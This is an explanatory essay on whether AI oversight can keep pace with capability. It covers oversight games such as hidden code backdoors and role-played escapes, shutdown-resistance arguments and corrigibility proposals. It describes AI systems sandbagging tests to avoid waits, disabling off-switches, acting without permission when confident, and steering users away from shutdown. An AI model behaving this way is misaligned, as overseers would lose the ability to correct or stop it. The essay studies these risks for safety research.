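A lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, where the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers would promise not to cross an agreed limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham,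 2026) puts the recent fall in loss for OpenAI's models at 0.156 a year. At that pace, a company would go from 0.7 to 0.68 in about seven weeks.

Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that loss is hard to compare between companies because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.65, so the second seems much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would largely fix this.

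Other problems are harder to fix. Kaplan points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A company could also make a capable model look weak. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z because it gives every token containing one a probability of zero. Its loss is infinite, but it may be able to do almost anything else. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

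Better algorithms would also accumulate unused while the limit was in force, and a company could use them to catch up quickly if it broke the limit or once the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because the time gained may outweigh the drawbacks of the later burst of progress, and governments could lift the limit gradually.

Amodei's waiting period depends on a judgement about whether a model is "significantly" more capable. A company could try to avoid the wait by making improvements too small to look significant, even though ten steps of 3% compound to 34%. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) closes this loophole by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so small improvements accumulate until they trigger a new wait. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact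 version, so it could not start the wait with a weak version and then use a stronger one. Until the wait ended, it could use that version only for safety testing. Someone would still have to measure capability, and a model that recognised the tests could avoid the wait by doing badly on them.

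## Is capability growing faster than oversight?

People who want developers to wait and people who expect every safeguard to fail both assume that AI's capability is growing faster than people's ability to oversee it. This assumption contains three claims: capability is rising, the rise is accelerating, and oversight is improving more slowly. Capability is clearly rising, and there is good but incomplete evidence that the rise has accelerated, mainly on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Hardly anyone measures oversight in a comparable way, so the claim that it is falling behind depends on a few experiments and on what is known about people who supervise machines.

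### Rising scores

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year.

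Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5 in June. At 14 points a year, the record would have reached only about 168 by November. However, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that this is only one data point.

The models do less well at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. This is a reason to be cautious about reading the index as a measure of how many jobs AI can do. The result is less reassuring about oversight, because a system can exceed its overseers in one field, such as computer security, long before it could replace them.

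### Is the rise accelerating?

The answer depends partly on the scale used to measure capability. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. If the horizon doubles every six months, from one hour to two and then four, it grows by more hours each time, but it rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI uses the logarithmic scale, so it counts progress as accelerating only if the doublings come faster.

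Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of AI capability and checks how well each curve predicts later results. Progress sped up on three measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate straight lines fit these three best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. There is a jump between the lines, and the one for reasoning models is two to three times as steep. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It uses programming tasks that allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a kind of task developers have not concentrated on in training.

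The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. A new training method could also raise the rate of progress once without causing further acceleration. Progress would keep accelerating if each model helped researchers build the next one sooner, and METR looked for this effect at Anthropic.

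METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

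Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make some of the apparent acceleration an error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

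Outsiders cannot settle this question from public data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust. METR accepted no payment for the work, which makes the conclusion easier to trust, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

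Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second a forecast.

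Anthropic's early warning threshold may have come too late to serve as a warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) adds that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration under way. If a developer with all the data can be months late to recognise a change of pace, a regulator with less data will probably do no better.

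Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant acceleration in its own progress, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one model's unusually high score to more compute and investment. But in an interview at the end of November, covered by The News International, Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. Kavukcuoglu may have meant any use of AI in research, which would fit the October report better. Overall, there is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic has accelerated, but weaker evidence that AI has accelerated the whole field.

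### What a doubling implies

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from training compute as well as better methods. If methods used to account for half of progress and compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

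Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, and compute stays fixed, discovery speeds up only by the square root of the increase in labour. Tripling the rate of discovery therefore takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure, but people's impressions of their own productivity are weak evidence.

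Cotra worries that this will compound, and says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. It also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

The same help could speed up research on oversight. If it sped up both kinds of research equally, faster progress would not by itself leave overseers further behind. But AI has improved most on tasks where software can check the results, and it is often hard to check whether an oversight method works. When a method finds no deception, there may have been none, or the method may have missed it. Experiments can avoid this problem by giving a model a secret task, so that the researchers know what the method should find.

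### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, use such experiments to ask how a weaker overseer's chances change as the system it oversees becomes more capable. They call the overseer the Guard and the system trying to get past it the Houdini. Each gets a score for its skill at a particular game, using the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's score is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

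p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Players with equal scores each win half of their games. A Guard that is 400 points behind wins 9.1% of games. To win 99%, it has to be almost 800 points ahead.

Each model also has a score for general ability, which Engels and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They assume that skill at the game rises in a straight line with general ability, except that extra ability makes no difference to a model too weak to play or one that already plays perfectly. The slope of that line is the number of game points a model gains for each extra point of general ability. If the Houdini's slope is 2 and the Guard's is 1, raising both models' general ability by the same amount helps the Houdini more.

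They tried four games, with language models in the main roles:

- In Mafia, a group of players tries to identify the one member who is secretly working against them.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard is the judge.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a computer program and another inspects the program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to contain an AI in a role-played story, and a third model decides what happens.

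In three of the games, Guards improved more with capability than Houdinis did. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, while more capable Houdinis did about as well as less capable ones. In Mafia both sides improved, but the Guards improved faster. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis improved steeply with capability and Guards barely improved. More capable models were better at writing flawed programs that still passed the ordinary tests, which the game also required, but they were no better at hiding the flaws.

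This is better news for overseers than the sceptics' arguments might suggest. But the models were from 2025 or earlier, and they misbehaved because their instructions told them to. The flaws were often obvious to people, and when a model talks its way out of confinement in a fictional scenario, that does not show that it could escape from a real computer. Debate results also varied by question set. On one of the four sets, neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability.

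### Chains of overseers

Overseers might handle a large capability gap by dividing it into smaller ones. A trusted model oversees a slightly more capable one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target model. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the steps' chances.

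If the target is 400 points more capable in general than the first Guard and both slopes equal 1, the outcome depends on the "domain gap", which is how far the target is ahead of the first Guard at the game itself. A Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability have even chances with a domain gap of 400, but the Guard would win ten times out of 11 with a gap of 0.

| Number of steps | Chance of success, domain gap 400 | Chance of success, domain gap 0 |
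| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

In the game that favours neither side, four steps of 100 points each give the Guard a 36% chance of succeeding at each step and only a 1.7% chance of succeeding at all four. Smaller steps are easier, but not by enough to make up for having more of them. In the game that favours the Guard, two steps give it a 76% chance at each step and a 57.7% chance overall. Adding a third step lowers the overall chance.

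Chaining overseers therefore helps only when the task strongly favours the overseer. In this example, two steps beat one only if a Guard would win more than about 73% of games against an equally capable Houdini. Developers who plan to have each generation of AI supervise the next need to find or design tasks where hiding a failure is much harder than spotting one. A machine-checked proof is an extreme case, because checking it is far easier than finding it.

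The calculation also treats the steps as independent. The chain could succeed up to 76% of the time if the two 76% steps tended to fail in the same cases, but only 52% of the time if they never failed together. The scheme also requires a model that has lost one game to its overseer to become the next overseer, and it may not be fit for that role.

When Engels and colleagues applied the theory to their own games, using the best number of steps for each, they estimated these success rates at a general gap of 400:

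| Game | Estimated success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest rate, but it is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half of the time. Random moves almost never win the other three games. The rates are low even where the slopes favour the Guard, because the first Guard in the chain starts so far behind, and they generally fall as the target becomes more capable.

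Engels and colleagues compare such figures with safety standards in other industries. American rules require aircraft to have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours, and nuclear reactors to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. The games they studied are too simple for the failure rates to carry over to real systems, but nothing in the results suggests that nested oversight is close to meeting those standards.

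Acceleration widens the gap between the newest model and the model trusted to oversee it. If it takes six months to establish that a model is trustworthy enough to oversee others, the trusted overseer is 7 index points behind the newest model when capability grows by 14 points a year, and 14 points behind when it grows twice as fast.

The other effect is that overseers face dangerous tests more often. Suppose that each new generation of AI brings a chance p of losing control permanently, and that a generation arrives every τ years. The time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

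t = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p).

With a 10% risk per generation and a new generation every six months, this "control half-life" is 3.3 years. If generations arrive every three months and the risk per generation stays the same, it is 1.6 years. Reducing the risk to 1% would help much more than returning to six months between generations. With a 1% risk and six months per generation, the half-life would be 34 years.

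### People as judges

The overseers in these games were AI models, but at some point people have to decide whether to trust them. To decide, they might question a model, read arguments on both sides or check its claims online. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested simple versions of these methods on people who knew that the model was usually but not always right.

In one study, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they talked to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In another study, people researched the model's answers online, some with guidance from the model on how to check its claims. With or without this guidance, they became more confident in its answers,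 even the wrong ones.

The model is old, and a better assistant might give better guidance. But the bias is in the people, and it may well get stronger as they come to expect the model to be right. Recchia and colleagues review other experiments that suggest this. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges who heard from a single AI adviser agreed with it more as it became more capable. Since the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, the judges' accuracy fell. Debate did better in the same line of research, because an opponent has a reason to expose the adviser's mistakes.

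Earlier results were more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggested that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. If the model is right 75% of the time and a person knows a random fifth of the answers, this strategy is right 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80% of the time, even though the person never evaluates what the model said. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

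Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) review of 106 experiments found a similar pattern. Teams of people and AI usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A human overseer may still be worth having in the second case, because catching a rare disaster could justify a few extra everyday mistakes. But these experiments measured average accuracy, which gives little idea of how often people would catch such a disaster.

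Overseers may also lose skills that they no longer practise. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined colonoscopies at four Polish clinics. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, people who rely on AI to find errors will get worse at noticing the errors that it misses. Regular practice without the AI might prevent this, but it would take up some of the time that the AI saves.

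AI can increase the amount of activity that overseers examine. Software can read every action of the 1,000 agents in the earlier example, where the human reviewer read only 0.06%. AI helps less with actions that are hard to judge or concealed, especially if the monitors share blind spots, like the nine AI judges whose votes were worth about two independent ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an early test in which one model worked on a task, sometimes while secretly pursuing another, and a second model tried to detect the secret task. The monitor's accuracy depended on the two models' relative capabilities, so a monitor that is good enough today may not be good enough for the next model.

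### The missing measure

At present, nobody can compare the growth of capability and oversight as they can compare the growth of prices and wages, because there is an index for capability but only scattered results for oversight, from particular games and tasks. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) states the aim of finding scaling laws for automated monitors, which would predict how well the monitors work as models change. These laws would cover one part of oversight but leave out the people who act on the monitors' warnings.

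Researchers could measure oversight on the same scale as capability by defining oversight capacity as the highest level of capability at which overseers still catch, say, 99% of serious failures on a fixed budget. Both would then be scores on the capabilities index, and people could see whether the gap widens each year. Testers could estimate the overseers' score by planting serious flaws in realistic work by a new model and giving the overseers the tools and older models they would normally use. They would need to repeat this for every generation and include some trials in which human overseers work alone, to reveal any loss of skill.

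Such tests would require many planted failures. Overseers would have to catch 299 in a row to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 99%, and about 30,000 in a row to show that they catch at least 99.99%. The planted failures might also be easier to find than those a capable system would produce on its own, and a system that recognised the test might hold back its best attempts. The results would therefore be more trustworthy when overseers failed than when they succeeded.

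Even so, they would give the two sides a better basis for debate. If the gap between capability and oversight stayed the same or narrowed over several generations of models, there would be less reason for a long delay. If it widened even when developers spent much more on oversight, it would be hard to justify building the next model on schedule.

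## Would a capable system accept being switched off?

Overseers who cannot judge everything a system does can still limit the damage if they can switch it off when something looks wrong. Someone needs the physical means and legal authority to stop it, and the system must not interfere. A capable system might interfere by hiding what it is doing or by persuading its operators not to stop it. Researchers have therefore looked for designs that give a system no reason to interfere.

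### Why a goal is a reason to keep running

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says of a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Such a machine has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it does not fear death. Suppose that it scores 100 points for delivering the coffee, and that there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 90. If it can disable the switch by giving up 1 point, its expected score rises to 99, so a machine that maximises its expected score will disable the switch. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal, such as curing cancer.

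Krakovna and Kramar use this to predict how trained systems will behave in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Training shapes a system's choices in the situations it meets, but may leave open what it will value in new ones. Suppose that in a new situation the system can either shut down or move to any of nine states that it can keep returning to. For each set of values under which shutting down is best, swapping the value of shutdown with that of one of the nine states gives another set that fits the training equally well, but under which shutting down is no longer best. Nine such swaps are possible, so if the system is equally likely to have learned any of these sets of values, and cares enough about the future, the chance that it will shut down is at most one in ten.

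Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that all these sets of values are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if they have never seen one, and AI models also apply much of what they learn to new cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that we can infer little about what an agent will do with the values it has from what it would do under most rearrangements of them.

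Thorstad also points out that the coffee argument deals with only one goal at a time. A system that cares about people's wishes as well as coffee might lose more by resisting shutdown than it gains. And if carrying on would lead to a catastrophe, that would frustrate many of the system's other goals too. So to show that systems would resist shutdown when it matters most, the argument needs further assumptions about what they value and how much.

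This is a fair criticism of the claim that resistance is likely. But an off-switch is mainly for cases where training has gone wrong, and then nobody can count on the system to care about people's wishes. A design that removes the incentive to resist, whatever the system's goals, would be worth having even if Thorstad is right.

### Interruptions that teach nothing

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked how a system could learn from experience without learning to avoid interruptions. A mowing robot, for example, might earn 6 points for mowing the front lawn and 10 for the back. On half the days, children are playing at the back, so the owner stops the robot at the gate and sends it home with nothing. Setting out for the back lawn therefore earns an average of only 5 points, and the robot may learn to stay at the front. A more capable robot might learn to set out when the owner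 is not looking.

Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Suppose a step earns a reward r and leads to a situation s′. A method called Sarsa moves its estimate of the step's value towards

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that comes next, Q is the estimated value of that action, and γ is the weight on the future. If the owner sends the robot home, a′ is "go home", so the interruption lowers the estimate. Q-learning instead uses

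r + γ max Q(s′, a),

where the maximum is over all the actions available in s′. The best action at the gate is to go on and mow, so the estimate stays at 10 (taking γ as 1) even when the owner intervenes. The robot only needs to finish the trip often enough to learn what it is worth.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa as "safely interruptible" because interruptions do not distort what these algorithms learn by trial and error. This property is useful but narrow, since a system that can read about its own off-switch can find out without trial and error that somebody might use it.

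### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues tried to give systems a positive reason to accept shutdown. In their off-switch game, a system has the goal of doing what is good for a person but is unsure what that is. Given a possible action, it can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to the person, who then allows the action or switches the system off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

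- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who never makes mistakes is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the action only when it is good.

The system does best by deferring. The off-switch is useful to it because the person's decision contains information that it lacks.

Now suppose that the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e. If e is above about 43%, this value is negative and the system does better to switch itself off. That is harmless, but only because this system is rather unsure whether the action is good.

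Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −20, and a blocked one 0. If the system assigns probability p to the action being good, and the human misjudges the action with probability e, acting at once is worth 30p − 20 and deferring to the human is worth 10p(1 − e) − 20(1 − p)e. As p rises, a lower human error rate is enough to make acting at once worth more than deferring.

| System's confidence that the action is good | Human error rate above which deferring stops paying | What the system does above that rate |
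| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 18% | Acts without permission |
| 99% | 2% | Acts without permission |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | Acts without permission |

A system that is certain the action is good gets 10 by acting and 10(1 − e) by deferring. Deferring gains it nothing even if the overseer is perfect, and lowers its payoff if the overseer ever makes mistakes.

A system more capable than its overseers is likely to be in the lower rows of the table. It will often have good grounds for confidence, and people make more mistakes when they judge work they don't understand. Its confidence might also be misplaced. Carey and Everitt (2023) note in *Human Control* that such systems may ignore instructions if they start with a mistaken view of what people value. People would then be unable to correct that view.

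Thorstad argues that a request to stop is itself evidence of danger. Suppose a system is 90% sure that its action is good, and the person overseeing it makes mistakes 10% of the time. If that person orders it to stop, its confidence should fall to 50%. If a good outcome is worth 10 and a bad one −20, carrying on is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the system stops. A system that was 99% sure beforehand will still be about 92% sure after the order, and will expect to gain 7.5 by carrying on. But if the bad outcome is a catastrophe worth −1,000, carrying on is worth about −74, and even this system stops.

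This is a good answer for a system that shares people's view of what counts as a catastrophe and admits that it might cause one, but it does not help with a system that is certain there is no danger or does not care.

Giving the person more information does not always help either, and can make the system less willing to wait for the person's decision. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) describes this result in a version of the game, due to Garber and colleagues, in which the person and the system observe different things.

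### Building deference in

If a system's own reasons for deferring can run out, designers could try to make deference part of the design. Nate Soares and colleagues did the early theoretical work on this in 2015. As Carey and Everitt quote them, a corrigible system must at least do the following:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
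- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Utility indifference, the first method researchers proposed, compensates the system for the reward it would lose by being shut down. If the system expects 100 points for finishing its task and 30 if someone stops it, it receives another 70 when someone stops it. It then gains nothing by preventing or provoking a shutdown.

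But a system that does not care whether anyone presses the button has no reason to keep the button working. If the button breaks and the system loses 1 point by repairing it, the system does better to leave it broken. Carey and Everitt add that the system has no reason to make sure it receives the right instruction, or to avoid building other systems that resist shutdown. They describe safe interruptibility as a variant of the same method. A later version, causal indifference, gives the system a reason to prepare for every instruction and to avoid building systems that resist, but no reason to keep people properly informed. In 2023, Carey and Everitt knew of no algorithm that made systems accept correction in all plausible toy examples.

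Nayebi claims to have the first complete solution for the off-switch game. He proves that no single score can meet all the requirements in every setting where a system could tamper with its own rewards and where some catastrophes earn it points. His system therefore has five separate goals in a strict order:

1. Wait for the human's decision.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions with large or irreversible effects.
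5. Do the task.

Each goal has enough weight that the goals below it cannot outweigh it. Suppose the task can add or subtract at most 10 points, and the first goal gives 50 points for waiting and −50 for acting without permission. Acting without permission instead of waiting lowers the system's score on the first goal by 100 points and can raise its task score by at most 20. The system therefore waits even if it is certain that the human is wrong, which avoids the problem with the original game.

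The proof allows for imperfect training, but its upper limit on the chance of failure rises in proportion to the errors in what the system has learned. If those errors are large enough, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. This matters because developers train today's language models and hope that the right goals result, rather than writing the goals in as a list with weights. Nayebi also shows that obedience does not guarantee good results. To prove that people benefit on balance, he has to assume that they switch the system off whenever they should expect it to do more harm than good, which is difficult for overseers when the system is more capable than they are.

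### Obedient but indispensable

Even perfect obedience may not be enough to keep a system under human control. Carey and Everitt imagine a highly capable chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people in conversation. It could disobey a request to stop, for example by opening a new window. It could also obey every instruction but steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop.

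Their definition of a system that is safe to instruct has three parts:

- Obedience: the system shuts down whenever someone tells it to.
- Vigilance: the system makes sure that the human asks for shutdown whenever shutdown would be better than letting it continue.
- Caution: shutting the system down does not leave people worse off than a neutral baseline, which counts as zero.

The third part is there because an obedient system with a vigilant overseer can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose a hospital's system has started to do harm, and letting it run is worth −10 to the hospital. But over the years the hospital has got rid of its old records and the staff who knew how to work without the system, so switching it off is worth −50. The overseer compares the two values and never orders a shutdown, so the system keeps running without disobeying anyone.

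Carey and Everitt prove that when all three parts are in place, people do not lose by having the system. If continuing is worse than shutdown, the vigilant human asks for shutdown and the obedient system complies. The result is therefore always at least as good as shutdown, which caution ensures is worth at least zero.

An organisation that gives a system more and more work will make it indispensable, even if the system never plans this. Organisations can therefore supply part of the caution themselves by keeping an alternative ready. If the hospital had kept enough staff and records to reduce the loss from a shutdown from 50 to 5, the overseer would compare −10 for leaving the system on with −5 for switching it off, and would switch it off.

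Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the definition still permits some manipulation. A system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant overseer would leave it on, because the benefits outweigh the harm. The definition also requires constant supervision by overseers who can tell when a system is doing harm.

### No preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved several theorems about why it is hard to make a system indifferent to shutdown. Under some mild conditions, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button, and an agent that prefers to shut down will try to get the button pressed. The agent leaves the button alone only if it has no preference. Thornley uses "prefers" to mean only that an agent reliably chooses one option over another.

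Such a lack of preference is usually fragile. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover between zero and five in either a short life or a long one. That gives 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are "complete", meaning roughly that any lack of preference is an exact tie that the slightest improvement to either option would break. The agent can then lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. In the others, at least 30, it has a reason to interfere with the button.

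Patience makes the problem worse. An agent that would give up discovering 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow will, in some cases, also give up those 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. Useful agents have to be patient, so the agents that people most want to build are also willing to give up the most to keep running.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes to avoid these results by training agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent has preferences between futures of the same length but none between futures of different lengths, however good or bad either future is. People sometimes have similar gaps. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though you prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

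Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent acts as if it could not change the chance of shutdown. It scores each option by adding up the option's value for each possible length of time before shutdown, ignoring how likely each length is. In the following example, the agent loses 1 point if it tampers with the off-switch, whether or not the tampering succeeds.

| Option | Short future | Long future | Ordinary expected value | Sum that ignores the probabilities |
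| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the switch alone | 50% chance, worth 4 | 50% chance, worth 10 | 7 | 14 |
| Tamper with the switch | 10% chance, worth 3 | 90% chance, worth 9 | 8.4 | 12 |

An ordinary agent tampers with the switch because 8.4 is more than 7, while Thornley's agent leaves it alone because 14 is more than 12. The result is the same whether the points stand for money in the user's bank account or something nobody wants, such as endless paperclips. Thornley therefore sees the proposal as a third line of defence, for cases in which developers have failed both to make an agent want what people want and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

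One worry is that others could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences by leading it through a series of trades until it has paid for something it could have had for free. The agent might then complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid being exploited by making a plan and sticking to it.

### Training agents to be shutdownable

Thornley's proposal has the advantage that researchers can test it on today's models. The training method pays an agent less for choosing the same length of future again and again. An agent plays many rounds of the same game, and in round i it receives

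λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

for collecting a coin of value c. Here a is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could have collected at the chosen length, and λ is a constant below 1, which the researchers set at 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one in all of the first four rounds. In the fifth round, the long one pays 0.9² = 81% of the normal reward and the short one pays 0.9⁻² = 123%. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it does best to choose between the lengths at random and then collect as much as it can.

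Thornley and colleagues first showed that this works for very simple agents, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Cullen and colleagues then tried it on neural networks that moved around small grids, collecting coins and sometimes pressing a button that delayed shutdown. In 200 grids they had not seen in training, the networks chose fairly evenly between earlier and later shutdown. They were also 11% to 18% better than conventionally trained networks at collecting the coins available before the shutdown time they chose. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the networks from memorising the training grids.

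A newer version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes a harder test with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In training, the models only chose between futures, but in the test they could give something up to make a longer future more likely, which always raised their expected score. Training lowered Qwen's average probability of influencing shutdown in this way from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. It was the most likely choice on more than half of the questions before training and on 1% or fewer afterwards.

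These results are encouraging because the models applied their training to a kind of choice it had not included. But a 23% to 30% chance of interfering is far too high for a safeguard, and answers to short multiple-choice questions may be weak evidence of how an agent would behave over days of work. Llama also overgeneralized, avoiding influence over shutdown even when influencing it would have improved its score at every length.

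Agents that create other agents are an unsolved problem. A reply in the online discussion of the newer version concedes that the proposal does not by itself stop an agent from creating others that resist shutdown. But exact copies would share the original's indifference, and the original would not put extra effort or resources into hiding what it was doing, so people would have a good chance of noticing.

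Thorstad objects that an agent trained to choose at random between short and long lives gives up too much. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short life or 1,000 in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long life and gets 1,000. An agent that chooses at random gets 500.5 on average, and the loss grows with the number of coins in the long life. Cullen and colleagues know about this loss. They measure usefulness by how well an agent does at whichever length it chooses, because rewarding total coins would teach it to prefer long lives. The loss may be acceptable for agents that could do great harm, but it gives developers a commercial reason to leave the training out.

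### A system that wants to be shut down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explores the opposite approach of making shutdown the system's main goal. The system would help people only as its second choice, while it could not shut itself down. Just as a steam boiler's safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high, the system would shut itself down when its abilities reached a dangerous level.

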